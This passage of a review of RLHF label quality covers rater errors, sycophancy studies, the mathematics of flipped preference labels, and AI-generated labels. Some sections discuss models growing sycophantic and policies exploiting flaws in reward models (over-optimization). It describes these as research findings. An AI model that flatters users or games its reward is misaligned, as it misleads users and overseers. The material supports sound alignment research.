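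In a much larger experiment, extra flattery even lowered ratings. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026), 1,500 people made decisions such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger. Many first discussed the decision with either an ordinary chatbot or a more sycophantic version. People found the more sycophantic version less useful and less enjoyable, and there was weaker evidence that they were less willing to use it again.

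These results are compatible if users like agreement only up to roughly the level that chatbots already show. The ordinary chatbot in Conlon and Schwardmann's study offered 63% more arguments for the user's initial inclination than against it. If that is close to what users like best, a developer who trains on their ratings has little reason to add or remove flattery. The thumbs-up clicks that OpenAI suspects made GPT-4o more sycophantic would then not fully explain the increase, and other changes in that update may have contributed.

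Participants in all these experiments rated answers addressed to them. Paid raters usually judge replies to someone else, and the preference for flattery seems weaker in the datasets used for RLHF. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) reports that preferred answers in Chatbot Arena, Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, and Community Alignment were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common. The largest differences often occurred where agreeing with the user was appropriate, so preferring the more validating answer in those cases was not a mistake.

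The evidence on length is weaker. Hosking and colleagues found that quality scores rose with length until the answers became repetitive. But longer answers often contain more useful information, and the researchers did not vary length separately from content. To show that raters reward length itself, an experiment would have to add words without adding content.

### Experts and newer models

Checking facts is still difficult for raters when the answers come from newer models. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, asked 475 people on Prolific to judge whether sentences from Google's Gemini were accurate. The participants had passed a general competence screen but were not specialists in fact-checking. They could search the web and took about 2.4 minutes per sentence. They were right 75.1% of the time across 1,918 sentences, compared with 87.7% for an AI system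 that Google DeepMind had built for the task. More careful human raters supplied the reference answers, so some of the participants' apparent mistakes may be errors in those answers. The 75.1% figure also doesn't show whether participants more often missed errors or flagged accurate sentences as wrong.

Experts miss errors as well. In *EduPanel* (2026), specialists reviewed an AI system's assessments of teaching videos, and some of the assessments contained planted errors. The specialists disagreed with only 44% of the planted errors, and also with 10% of the correct assessments. When most of a system's outputs are correct, even a 10% false-alarm rate can produce more mistaken objections than valid ones. If 100 of 1,000 assessments contained an error, experts with these rates would catch 44 and wrongly object to 90, so two thirds of their objections would be mistaken.

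*DeepFact* (2026), which tests fact-checking of long research reports written by AI, used a similar method with specialists who had PhD-level knowledge of the subject. The researchers altered real sentences to introduce errors such as invented references, faulty reasoning and overgeneralization, then hid these sentences among the claims the specialists had to check. The paper cites the result as evidence of "the unreliability of expert verification".

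The tasks in these studies differ too much to show whether raters have become better or worse at noticing errors since 2022, but raters still miss errors even with better models and better-qualified raters. The effect of assertiveness is less certain, because none of the newer experiments described here varied only how confident an answer sounded.

### What helps raters, and what it costs

Several kinds of help have made raters more accurate. The last two rows of the table come from different groups of sentences, so their baselines differ.

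| Help | What the study measured | Without help | With help | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI critiques (Saunders and colleagues) | Planted flaws found in summaries | 27% | 45% | More invalid criticisms |
| Majority vote (Jain and colleagues) | Correct verdicts on all sentences | 75.1% | 80.6% | About 5.5 ratings per sentence |
| Practice (Jain and colleagues) | Correct verdicts on all sentences | 75.1% | 82.7% | Probably slower work |
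| Search results and quotations (Jain and colleagues) | Correct verdicts on sentences where the AI was unsure | 69.3% | 73.3% | Building the search tool |

In Saunders and colleagues' experiment, assisted raters saw up to eight critiques written by a model, which they could copy, edit or ignore. Assistance did not noticeably slow them down, apart from the time spent writing more criticisms. The writers of the misleading summaries considered 73% of the unassisted criticisms valid and 71% of the assisted ones. But assisted raters made many more criticisms, and the reported averages imply that the number of invalid ones rose by roughly 70%, from about 0.23 to 0.39 per summary.

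AI critiques of code involved a similar trade-off. McAleese and colleagues found that contractors wrote more thorough reviews with CriticGPT's help than alone. The assisted contractors also reported more imaginary bugs and trivial complaints, though fewer than CriticGPT did by itself. The researchers could adjust how many problems CriticGPT listed, but longer lists contained more real bugs and more false ones. They don't know which balance would be best for RLHF, because they never trained a model on the assisted contractors' judgements.

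Raters' accuracy depends heavily on what the AI shows them. Jain and colleagues tested nine forms of help on sentences about which their AI system was unsure. When raters saw the system's reasoning and verdict, they were right 84% to 86% of the time if the verdict was correct, but did significantly worse than unassisted raters if it was wrong. Overall, this help made no clear difference to accuracy. When raters saw only search results and relevant quotations, they did better than unassisted raters where the AI was right and no worse where it was wrong. This was the only form of help that clearly raised overall accuracy.

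The search results and quotations no longer helped in a later round with people from the same pool, who had gained experience by then. Unassisted accuracy across all sentences reached 82.7%, and showing the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made raters less accurate. Jain and colleagues attribute the higher accuracy to practice, but raters also worked more slowly, completing about 13 ratings an hour in the later round (including assisted ratings), compared with 25 in the first. Weaker raters may also have dropped out. The study can't show how much of the improvement came from skill and how much from spending longer on each rating.

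None of these experiments varied only the time limit, so they don't show how many errors an extra minute would prevent. Contractors missed planted bugs after 50 minutes, which suggests that time is not enough when a reviewer lacks the relevant knowledge. A simple checklist might help with some errors, since Hosking's raters gave quality scores that matched the errors more closely when they had first checked for specific errors. Adding this check costs little in software but raises labour costs, as Hosking's team paid twice as much for it as for a quality score alone.

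Current AI critics can find many planted errors, but they too miss certain kinds. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The worst AI reviewer caught 30, the best caught 71, and all of them together caught 93. The other seven were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. He did not count false alarms, so it isn't clear how much time a human rater would lose on mistaken objections.

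A rater who receives a correct warning may also ignore it. In *EduPanel*, experts could revise their ratings after seeing the AI's assessment, but they did so in 17% of cases where the assessment was right and 21% of cases where it contained a planted error. Noticing a problem affects training only if it changes the label, so a developer who pays for an AI critic needs to check whether raters' final choices change.

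Most of these experiments asked raters to judge one answer, while RLHF usually asks them to choose between two. Suppose one answer has a hidden flaw, and raters always pick the better answer, the one without the flaw, when they notice it. If they notice it 27% of the time, as in Saunders and colleagues' experiment, and otherwise choose at random, they will pick the better answer in about 64% of comparisons. With AI critiques and a 45% detection rate, that rises to about 73%. If the flawed answer sounds more confident and raters choose it 60% of the time when they miss the flaw, the two figures fall to 56% and 67%.

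## Theory and simulation: what wrong labels do to the trained model

How much a wrong label affects the trained model depends on the other labels. Random mistakes mostly cancel out, but mistakes that lean in one direction don't, and reinforcement learning can make them worse. A developer can make up for random mistakes by buying more labels. Much of this follows from the Bradley-Terry formula, and researchers have tested parts of it by deliberately flipping labels.

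### Random flips shrink the gaps between scores

Let p be the chance that a rater would choose answer A over answer B if nobody made mistakes. Suppose random slips then reverse each choice with probability e, whichever answer it favoured. The data will show A as the winner if the rater preferred A and no slip occurred, or if the rater preferred B and a slip did occur:

recorded chance of A = (1 − e) × p + e × (1 − p) = e + (1 − 2e) × p

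If e is 0.2, an 80% preference for A appears in the data as 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 68%. A Bradley-Terry reward model sets the gap between two scores to the logarithm of the odds. Clean labels would give a gap of log(0.80 / 0.20) = 1.39, but the noisy labels give log(0.68 / 0.32) = 0.75. *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) derives the same relationship.

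With enough data, the reward model still ranks A above B as long as e, the chance that a label is randomly flipped, is below 0.5. But the flips shrink large reward gaps more than small ones. When e is 0.2, the labels favor A at most 80% of the time, so the gap can't exceed 1.39 however much better A is. With a true preference of 99%, the gap should be 4.60 but is only 1.35.

Smaller reward gaps matter because training weighs the reward against the KL penalty. When a gap falls from 1.39 to 0.75, a β of 0.05 restrains the policy as much as a β of 0.09 would with clean labels. The developer can lower β to compensate, but no single value is right for every pair, because the gaps shrink by different proportions.

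The shrunken gaps are also inconsistent with each other. Suppose people prefer A to B 80% of the time and B to C 80% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, they should prefer A to C 94% of the time. If 20% of the labels are then flipped, the gaps become 0.75, 0.75 and 1.18. No three scores can produce these gaps, because the first two should add up to the third, so the reward model can't match all three even with unlimited data.

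### How many extra labels random mistakes cost

Flips also make each label less informative. A flip rate of e shrinks any difference in p by a factor of 1 − 2e in the recorded labels, and the information in a label depends on the square of that factor. For an evenly matched pair, a label therefore carries (1 − 2e)² times as much information as it would without flips.

| Share of labels flipped | Value of one label, in clean labels | Labels needed to replace one clean label |
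|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.64 | 1.6 |
| 20% | 0.36 | 2.8 |
| 25% | 0.25 | 4 |
| 30% | 0.16 | 6.3 |
| 40% | 0.04 | 25 |
| 45% | 0.01 | 100 |

*Provably Robust DPO* (Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) derives the same factor for a version of DPO that corrects for flipped labels. The proof compares upper limits on the error and relies on simplifying assumptions about the model, so the factor is only a rough guide to the actual effect of flipped labels. Flips reduce a label's value more when most people prefer the same answer. If 80% of people prefer one answer and mistakes reverse 25% of choices, a label is worth 0.18 of a clean one.

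A developer can use these values to estimate how much to pay for better raters. Cutting the error rate from 25% to 16% raises a label's value from 0.25 to 0.46, so it is worth paying up to 85% more per label.

The same arithmetic applies to the developer who can buy 30,000 judgements from raters who are right 75% of the time. A majority vote of three raters is wrong with probability 3 × 0.25² × 0.75 + 0.25³ = 15.6%, so it is worth 0.47 clean labels. Three single labels on different pairs are worth 3 × 0.25 = 0.75. Labelling 30,000 pairs once is therefore worth 7,500 clean labels, while voting on 10,000 pairs is worth about 4,700. Recording whether each vote was unanimous raises the value of a vote only to 0.52.

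This comparison assumes that raters make mistakes independently of each other, that every pair is equally hard and evenly matched, and that a new pair costs nothing beyond its label. The last assumption can easily fail. If obtaining a pair costs more than about 1.25 times as much as a label, for instance because an expert has to write the prompt, voting becomes better value.

*Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data* (Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar, 2017) proves a more general result for crowdsourced labels. With its algorithm, labelling many examples once each works better than labelling fewer examples repeatedly, if workers' quality exceeds a threshold. The algorithm must also estimate each worker's reliability, which the calculation above leaves out. It was tested on image recognition, not preferences.

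Extra data brings diminishing returns, so needing four times as many labels matters less than it might seem. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) used a reward model with 70 billion parameters in place of human raters and trained much smaller reward models on 600 to 300,000 of its comparisons. The highest true reward reachable by picking answers with the small models grew with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

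By that law, cutting 300,000 clean comparisons to 75,000 would lose only about a fifth of the improvement gained by going from 600 to 300,000. If randomly flipping 25% of labels has the same effect as a fourfold cut in data, it should do modest harm to a large project. This estimate combines two separate results, and nobody has tested it directly. Aouad and colleagues found the same law when 33.6% of labels differed from the noiseless ones, but they generated the noise from the Bradley-Terry model, which the training loss also assumes.

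### Mistakes that raters share

More labels don't help if raters tend to make the same mistake. Suppose one answer is right but hesitant, the other is wrong but confident, and raters choose the confident one 60% of the time. A majority of 25 labels is then wrong with probability 85%, and a majority of 101 labels with probability 98%. As labels accumulate, the reward model converges to a gap of 0.41 in favour of the wrong answer, and that order becomes more certain. In the flip formula, e is 0.6, so 1 − 2e is negative and the order reverses.

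An average error rate can hide this problem. Suppose a fifth of all pairs are like this one and raters are wrong on 12.5% of the others, so the overall error rate is 22%. If those errors were random flips, each label would be worth about 0.31 of a clean one, but here the labels on a fifth of the pairs do more harm than having none.

*From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) reports an extreme example from robotics, in which people's choices contradicted the programmed reward 60% of the time in one robot-hand task and 55% in another. Random slips should leave most choices right, so the people had probably either shared a misconception or judged something other than what the reward measured. In the second case, their choices were not necessarily errors.

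When Liu and colleagues built Skywork's reward models, adding 12 million uncurated pairs to their initial dataset produced almost no improvement. Yet about 290,000 curated pairs were enough for a model with 8 billion parameters to beat the best earlier open reward model, which had 70 billion. Random flips are a poor explanation for the lack of improvement, because even if 40% of the uncurated labels had been flipped at random, the 12 million pairs would still be equivalent to 480,000 clean ones. Shared errors, repetitive pairs or pairs unlike those in the tests are more plausible causes.

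*Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (2024) compares ways of dividing a budget between cheap, unreliable labels and expensive, reliable ones. When cheap labels cost one cent each, one training method did best with all or most of the money spent on them, at budgets up to about $1,000. At about $4,100, it did best with no cheap labels. If the errors in the cheap labels had been purely random, the better choice of label should have been roughly the same at every budget. This change suggests that some of the errors did not average out.

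Some money therefore has to go on finding out the right answer. In *Labels or Preferences?*, Dong, Hou and colleagues (2026) prove a version of this for a related statistical problem, in which people judge which of two AI-generated answers is closer to the truth. These judgements can make an estimate more precise, but without some true answers the estimate doesn't converge on the right value.

Shen, Yao and colleagues (2025) prove in *MiCRo* that when raters belong to groups with different preferences, a single Bradley-Terry model has an error that no amount of data removes, even if no rater ever makes a mistake.

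### Experiments that flip labels on purpose

In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) used DPO to train 770-million-parameter policies on two tasks, summarizing Reddit posts and holding helpful conversations. An 11-billion-parameter reward model supplied the correct labels and judged the results. The researchers made between 5% and 50% of the labels wrong by flipping them at random, by making mistakes more likely when two answers had similar scores, or by adding a random error to each answer's score before comparing them.

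When less than 30% of the labels were wrong, raising the error rate by ten percentage points lowered the policy's win rate against its starting version by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase could lower the win rate by 20 to 30 points. The policy still won more than half of its comparisons when 45% of the labels were wrong. This pattern fits the table of label values, in which a label keeps 16% of its value at an error rate of 30% but only 1% at 45%.

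At the same error rate, the three kinds of noise did similar harm, which Yang Gao and colleagues took as a sign that the rate matters rather than the type. However, all three kinds average out over many pairs, and none makes raters favour a particular style of answer, so the finding doesn't extend to mistakes that raters share. The team also found that a stronger KL penalty generally didn't reduce the damage, but that discarding low-confidence pairs helped with some kinds of noise.

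Later researchers have mostly flipped labels uniformly at random. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) describes the standard procedure, which is to pick a fixed share of pairs at random and swap the chosen and rejected answers. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues did this with 40% of 10,000 comparisons of film reviews, then trained GPT-2 Large to write positive reviews. Jialiang Wang and colleagues flipped labels in Anthropic's helpfulness data. They had GPT-5 compare each policy's answers with those of its starting version, and tested each reward model by having it pick the best of 20 answers. In *Learning Where It Matters*, Cho, Kim and Kim (2026) trained Mistral-7B with SimPO, a relative of DPO that doesn't use the starting model during training.

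| Experiment | Measure | No added flips | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large, reward model and PPO (Ray Chowdhury and colleagues) | Average reward, with a clean-label result of 0.99 | 0.99 | – | 0.78 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, reward model (Wang and colleagues) | Win rate | 80.0% | 78.3% | 69.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, DPO (Wang and colleagues) | Win rate | 85.4% | 80.4% | 69.8% |
| Qwen-3-1.7B, reward model (Wang and colleagues) | Win rate | 63.4% | 55.5% | 43.9% |
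| Mistral-7B, SimPO (Cho and colleagues) | Win rate adjusted for length | 32.1% | 25.1% | – |

The damage varies a lot between models. With 20% of the labels flipped, the Llama reward model dropped by less than two points and the Qwen one by about eight. With 40% flipped, the answer that the Qwen reward model scored highest out of 20 lost to the starting model's ordinary answer more often than it won.

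The original labels in Anthropic's data already contain mistakes, so the "no added flips" results don't show what clean labels would achieve. If a random 20% of the original labels were wrong, flipping 20% of all labels at random would make 32% wrong, and flipping 40% would make 44% wrong. The experiments may have tested higher error rates than the stated flip rates.

In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used graded labels, which record how strongly a rater prefers an answer on a seven-level scale. When they replaced 25% of the labels with random ones, their Llama-3.1-8B reward model's average accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test, fell from 84.3% to 80.4%. With 50% replaced, it fell to 75.7%. These replacement rates can't be compared directly with flip rates, because a random label on this scale reverses a preference only three times in seven. Replacing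 half of the labels therefore reverses about 21% of preferences.

They also moved labels one level up or down and found little effect, even after moving all of them. They call this noise "systematic", but they chose the direction at random for each label. A one-level move can turn a slight preference into a tie, but it can't reverse a preference. The result shows that reward models tolerate imprecise ratings of preference strength, but it doesn't show that they tolerate bias.

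### How realistic the injected noise is

Uniform flips imitate misclicks reasonably well, since a misclick can happen on any pair, but they poorly imitate the errors of a rater who can't judge a hard answer or falls for a persuasive one. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) argues that noise in preference data typically depends on the example, because complex or ambiguous prompts produce more disagreement. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) models the chance of a flip as a function of the pair's content.

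Flipping every label with the same probability can overstate the harm from wrong labels, since real raters probably make fewer mistakes when one answer is clearly better. It can also understate the harm, since real mistakes may follow a pattern that the reward model can learn.

Cho and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B on Anthropic's data and flipped labels according to answer length, which taught the model to prefer shorter answers. When they flipped 20% or more of the labels this way, Dr. DPO, a loss designed to resist noise, did worse than ordinary DPO. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, where the flips were random, Dr. DPO had clearly outperformed DPO. A loss that helps with random mistakes can therefore make results worse when the mistakes follow a pattern. The error rates in these experiments are similar to those measured in real raters, but none of the experiments made a wrong label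 more likely when the wrong answer sounded confident, which is a more complicated pattern than length.

### A loss that corrects for flips

If a developer knows the flip rate, the correction is simple. The ordinary loss treats σ(Δ) as the chance of the recorded choice, where Δ is the chosen answer's score minus the rejected one's. The flip formula gives the true chance of seeing that record:

corrected loss = −log [e + (1 − 2e) × σ(Δ)]

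This matches the loss that Wang and colleagues derive, except for a constant that doesn't affect training. When e is 0, it becomes the ordinary loss.

The corrected loss gives less weight to labels that strongly contradict the reward model's scores. Under the ordinary loss, the accidental click on the blunt reply to the panicking speaker, at a score gap of 1.2, pushed the scores about three times as hard as a correct label would. Under the corrected loss with e set to 0.2, it pushes them only about twice as hard as a correct label would. At a gap of 5, the wrong label would have nearly the largest possible effect under the ordinary loss and almost none under the corrected one. But a correct label would also have almost no effect under the corrected loss if the reward model strongly favored the wrong reply.

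In the experiments, the correction usually helped. With 40% of labels flipped, it raised the win rate from 69.7% to 72.6% for the Llama reward model and from 43.9% to 58.2% for the Qwen reward model. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues used a different correction, which raised GPT-2's average reward from 0.78 to 0.94, close to the 0.99 achieved with clean labels.

Both corrections depend on a flip rate that developers rarely know, and in practice both teams treat it as a setting to tune. Wang and colleagues prove that overestimating it does no harm in theory, but they assume that everybody would prefer the same answer in each pair if nobody made mistakes. When people's tastes differ, overestimating it can do a lot of harm. Suppose 80% of people prefer the sympathetic reply and nobody misclicks. A developer who sets e to 0.2 treats the other 20%'s choices as errors, and training pushes the gap towards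 infinity. Developers can't prevent this by checking agreement rates, because those don't distinguish taste from error.

Some newer losses are designed to identify individual wrong labels instead, and they do better than guessing but are far from reliable. With 20% of labels flipped, the method in *PLC-DPO* (2026) estimated an average flip probability of 47% for flipped pairs and 20% for the others. In *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), 24% to 50% of the pairs the method flagged had actually been flipped.

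The second method's policies beat one trained by ordinary DPO on clean labels 53.4% of the time when 10% of the labels were flipped and 55.1% when 30% were. Correcting for noise can't explain why more noise would give a better result, so some of the advantage probably comes from another effect of the reweighting or from chance.

### Optimizing against a flawed reward model

Reinforcement learning can turn a small bias in the reward model into a large change in behaviour. Training that fully optimizes the KL-penalized reward multiplies the odds of one answer against another by exp(reward gap / β). Raters who chose a confident wrong answer 60% of the time created a gap of 0.41. With β at 0.05, that gap raises the odds of the wrong answer about 3,300-fold. A model that started with one such answer for every 20 right ones would end up with more than 160 wrong answers for each right one. With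 β at 0.25, the odds rise only fivefold, to one wrong answer for every four right ones.

Even without biased raters, a policy can exploit flaws in its reward model. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. In place of human raters, they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters to label 100,000 pairs without noise. They trained smaller reward models on most of these pairs, then selected answers by the smaller models' scores while tracking the gold score.

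The gold score rose at first and later fell, although the smaller model's score kept rising. This is called over-optimization. When the researchers generated n answers and kept the one with the highest score, the gold score followed this curve:

gold score = d × (α − β′ × d), where d = √(KL divergence from the starting model)

Here α measures the initial gain and β′ measures how quickly exploitation reduces it. (β′ is not the strength of the KL penalty.) The team chose the formula using data for up to 1,000 answers per prompt, then confirmed it using data for up to 60,000.

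Suppose the gold score peaks at a KL divergence of 4, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 150 answers. The curve implies that a quarter of the gain would be lost by a divergence of 9, or about 22,000 answers. Under reinforcement learning, the score also rose and then fell, but it followed a slightly different formula and the divergences were much larger. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning formula also fits DPO and related methods, although they train no separate reward model.

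Part of the explanation is luck. If each score is the answer's true quality plus a random error, the highest-scoring answer is usually both good and overrated. When the variance of the errors is a third of the variance of true quality, only three quarters of the apparent gain is real. But Leo Gao and colleagues show that normally distributed errors of this kind would only slow the improvement. The measured fall must therefore come from worse errors, such as the reward model greatly overrating unusual answers.

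In their experiments, reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. Beyond that, larger datasets produced higher gold scores and less over-optimization. Using four times as many comparisons improved results, but training four times on the same comparisons did not. The KL penalty worked much like stopping training early and did not raise the best achievable gold score.

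Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, repeated this kind of experiment with 25% of the labels flipped. They trained five reward models on the same data, each with a different random seed. When they chose the best of up to 12,500 answers, averaging the five scores prevented over-optimization with clean labels but not with flipped ones. Using the lowest score, or subtracting a penalty when the models disagreed, prevented it with both sets of labels.

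With PPO, these two cautious methods also needed a KL penalty to prevent over-optimization, but a penalty of 0.01 was enough. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, which noticeably reduced performance. The cautious methods work only when the five models disagree about an overrated answer. If raters consistently favour confident answers, all five will probably learn to do the same.

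## Trials that replace human labels with AI labels

Labels from a language model cost a small fraction of what people charge, but if the model is biased, the same bias affects every pair it labels, and buying more labels won't correct it. The case for AI feedback therefore depends on what kind of mistakes the model makes, as well as how many.

### The first direct comparison

Anthropic trained an assistant partly on AI labels in 2022 but didn't test whether human labels would have worked better. Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google made that comparison in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2024). They took existing datasets in which people had compared pairs of answers, and had a large version of the company's PaLM 2 model compare the same pairs. They trained one reward model on the human labels and another on the AI labels, used each to train a much smaller policy, and had people judge the results.

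| What people judged | Human labels | AI labels |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries preferred to the starting model's | 73% | 71% |
| The same, adjusted for length | 61% | 59% |
| Helpful answers preferred to the starting model's | 64% | 63% |
| The same, adjusted for length | 61% | 61% |
| Answers rated harmless (starting model: 64%) | 76% | 88% |

When people compared the two trained policies directly, they chose the one trained on AI labels 50% of the time for summaries and 52% for helpful conversation. Neither result differs significantly from an even split. AI labels did better only on harmlessness, where the human labels may have been a weak baseline because they came from Anthropic's crowdworkers, who often disagreed with the company's researchers.

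The AI labels matched at most 78% of human choices on summaries, 69% on helpfulness and 72% on harmlessness. Lee and colleagues consider 78% good because people agree with each other on 73% to 77% of summary pairs. But the researchers kept only the summary pairs on which the original rater was very confident, and those are probably easier to agree on.

The reward models trained on AI labels were also worse at predicting human choices outside their training data. Their accuracy on helpfulness was 67.8%, against 76.0% for those trained on human labels, yet the resulting policies were equally popular. One likely reason is that the test choices came from the same pool of raters as the human training labels. A reward model can score well by learning those raters' habits, which won't necessarily produce answers that other people like.

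Combining human and AI labels brought no improvement over human labels alone. A policy trained on both beat the starting model 71% of the time, compared with 74% for one trained only on human labels in the same test, and the difference was not significant.

### What an AI label costs

Lee and colleagues put the cost of an AI label at $0.06 and a human one at $0.67. Neither figure is a bill. For the AI label they used the 2023 list price of GPT-4, although PaLM 2 did the work. Each comparison took 830 tokens of input and 61 of output, and the model judged every pair twice, with the answers in swapped order:

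2 × (830 × $0.00003 + 61 × $0.00006) = $0.057

The human figure comes from Google Cloud's price list for labelling, which averaged about $0.11 per 50 words. A post and two summaries contain about 304 words, so labelling them costs $0.67, assuming the price depends only on length. The human figure leaves out the cost of training raters and the higher price of experts, and the AI figure leaves out the cost of setting up the labelling.

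AI labels have since become cheaper. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026) paid $28 at late-2025 prices for GPT-5.2 to label about 26,000 German TikTok comments, or $0.0011 each. Labels from people on Prolific cost them $0.083 each. A typical comment has only 14 words, so a comparison of two answers would cost more. The table gives an estimate, assuming the model still judges each pair twice.

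| Basis | Per comparison | 100,000 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues, GPT-4 at 2023 prices | $0.06 | $6,000 |
| GPT-5.2, if one judgement costs the same as a comment | $0.002 | $200 |
| GPT-5.2, if it costs 5 times as much | $0.011 | $1,100 |
| GPT-5.2, if it costs 25 times as much | $0.054 | $5,400 |
| Human label, Lee and colleagues | $0.67 | $67,000 |

The middle estimate seems reasonable for short answers. The highest could apply to long answers or to a model that reasons at length before choosing. Liu and colleagues assumed $0.01 to $0.05 per machine label in their sample budget, within the same range.

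At the middle estimate, checking the AI's labels could easily cost more than producing them. If a developer paid people $0.67 per comparison for 2,000 comparisons to test the labels, the check would cost $1,340, while all 100,000 AI labels would cost $1,100.

### Questions with a right answer

AI labels did less well in an experiment with a wider range of tasks. Li, Xiao and colleagues (*HRLAIF*, 2024) had the model behind ChatGPT at the time compare nine answers to each of 18,500 prompts in Chinese and English. Human evaluators then checked samples of 500 pairs from each main category. The AI picked the right winner in 78% of open questions, but only 56% of maths problems and 48% of multiple-choice questions, the last no better than chance. It tended to favour detail and attractive style over correctness.

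After training on these labels, the policy won more comparisons with its starting version, but evaluators found fewer of its answers satisfactory. The satisfaction rate fell by 4.58 percentage points, a net loss of 11 answers on a test of 240 prompts, so chance could explain the drop.

Ang Li and colleagues then gave the AI the correct solutions and had it check each final answer before comparing anything else. The accuracy of its labels rose to about 80% on maths and 82% on multiple choice. The satisfaction rate ended 2.08 points above where it started, a gain of only five answers. There is much stronger evidence that the labels improved than that the policy did.

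Current models are far better at maths than the 2023 model in this experiment, and developers now usually check maths answers automatically. The problem probably remains wherever a model can't identify the right answer, because it still has to choose one and may do so based on style.

### Choosing which pairs people should label

A developer can combine human and AI labels. In *Hybrid Preferences*, Miranda, Wang and colleagues (2025) built a system that sends some pairs of responses to people and the rest to a language model. To develop it, they created MultiPref, a dataset of more than 10,000 pairs, each labelled by both people and GPT-4. Zhang and colleagues also used MultiPref to study why raters disagree.

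The system works by predicting test scores, as Miranda explains in *Hybrid preferences* (2024), a summary for the Allen Institute for AI. The researchers trained reward models on different mixtures of human and GPT-4 labels and scored each model on RewardBench. They then fitted a quadratic regression that predicts the score from the kinds of pairs that people labeled. It might use the number of pairs with long prompts or with two similar answers. The regression can estimate the score of a new mixture without training another reward model, so the system simulates many mixtures and picks the one with the highest predicted score.

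The chosen mixtures produced reward models that scored 7% to 13% higher on RewardBench than those trained on only human or only AI labels. On MultiPref, sending about 37% of the pairs to people was enough to beat a fully human-labelled dataset. If that share held for 100,000 pairs, the human labels would cost about $25,000 instead of $67,000, and the AI labels would add about $700.

The system optimized its mixtures for RewardBench, though, so the gain on that test probably overstates the benefit. On other benchmarks, where the reward models picked the best of several answers, the gain was 2% to 3%. Liu and colleagues also found that once reward models score above about 80 on RewardBench, further gains don't reliably carry over to other tests.

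Human labels helped most on prompts of moderate complexity or moderate safety concern. Miranda suggests that simple prompts don't need a human label, while the hardest ones may be as difficult for people as for a model. Suppose a person and a model are both right 95% of the time on easy pairs and 60% on very hard ones, but on pairs in between the person is right 85% of the time and the model 70%. Paying a person to label the pairs would then improve the labels only in the middle group.

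### What human checks added at Skywork

While building Skywork's reward models, Liu and colleagues relabelled, in four ways, pairs that their raters had already labelled. The table shows how often the new labels matched the old ones.

| Labelling method | Objective pairs | Subjective pairs |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without AI tools | 81% | 76% |
| AI with human curation | 87% | 77% |
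| AI with human curation and similar labelled examples | 93% | 84% |

In the last method, software found similar pairs that people had already labelled and added as many as eight of them to the AI's instructions.

These percentages measure agreement with the project's labels, not accuracy. Raters produced those labels under the project's full protocol, which allowed AI tools, so a method that resembles this process will tend to reproduce its results, including the mistakes. The examples also show the AI how these raters tend to choose. If 10% of the original labels were wrong, an AI that was always right would match only 90% of them, while one that had learned to repeat some of the raters' errors could match 93%.

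Another of the team's experiments avoids this problem by testing the resulting reward models on outside benchmarks. In one round of the project, using AI alone to filter new training pairs raised the average score by 0.1 points, which could be due to chance. Human filtering raised it by 2.3 points, and giving the AI similar human-labelled examples added 0.9 points. However, one of the benchmarks is itself based on ratings from GPT-4, with human checks.

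Adding 12 million uncurated pairs barely improved Skywork's reward models. With curated data, the scores kept rising as the team added more. Most of the project's data came from language models, and the largest gains came in a stage where people labelled nothing. In that stage, language models and reward models that had learned from the earlier human checks decided which of millions of pairs to keep, so a modest number of human labels influenced millions of automatic decisions.

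Many of the discarded pairs were useful once the team swapped the chosen and rejected answers. Adding these reversed pairs raised the best reward model's average score from 85.8 to 88.6, which suggests that many of the original labels favoured the worse answer. Liu and colleagues didn't have the budget to check the discarded pairs thoroughly. They also couldn't afford to use the newest models for all the automatic labelling, so their AI-only result may not apply to stronger models.

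### Newer models and expert judges

In the TikTok experiment, people and GPT-5.2 both judged whether each comment referred to immigrants or immigration policy and whether it portrayed immigrants negatively. Hakimi and colleagues trained small hate-speech classifiers on each set of labels and tested them against the majority verdict of several people. Classifiers trained on 3,800 AI labels did about as well as those trained on 3,800 human labels, or slightly better. With nearly 25,000 AI labels, the classifiers beat those trained on 3,800 human labels in three of four cases, at about a tenth of the cost.

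*The Differential Reasoning Router* (2026) cites an earlier study with the opposite result, in which Mohta and colleagues (2023) found that models trained on AI labels consistently did worse than models trained on human labels. The difference could be due to better AI models or to the task, because each human training label for the TikTok comments came from one crowdworker and the crowdworkers agreed only moderately with each other.

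*Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) is closer to RLHF. It replaced 50,000 original labels in Anthropic's dataset with labels from a probe, a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activity. Four people compared policies trained on each set of labels. The probe's labels produced the better policy under IPO, a relative of DPO, but the original labels produced the better one under DPO. With only 250 judgements per comparison, these results don't establish which labels are better.

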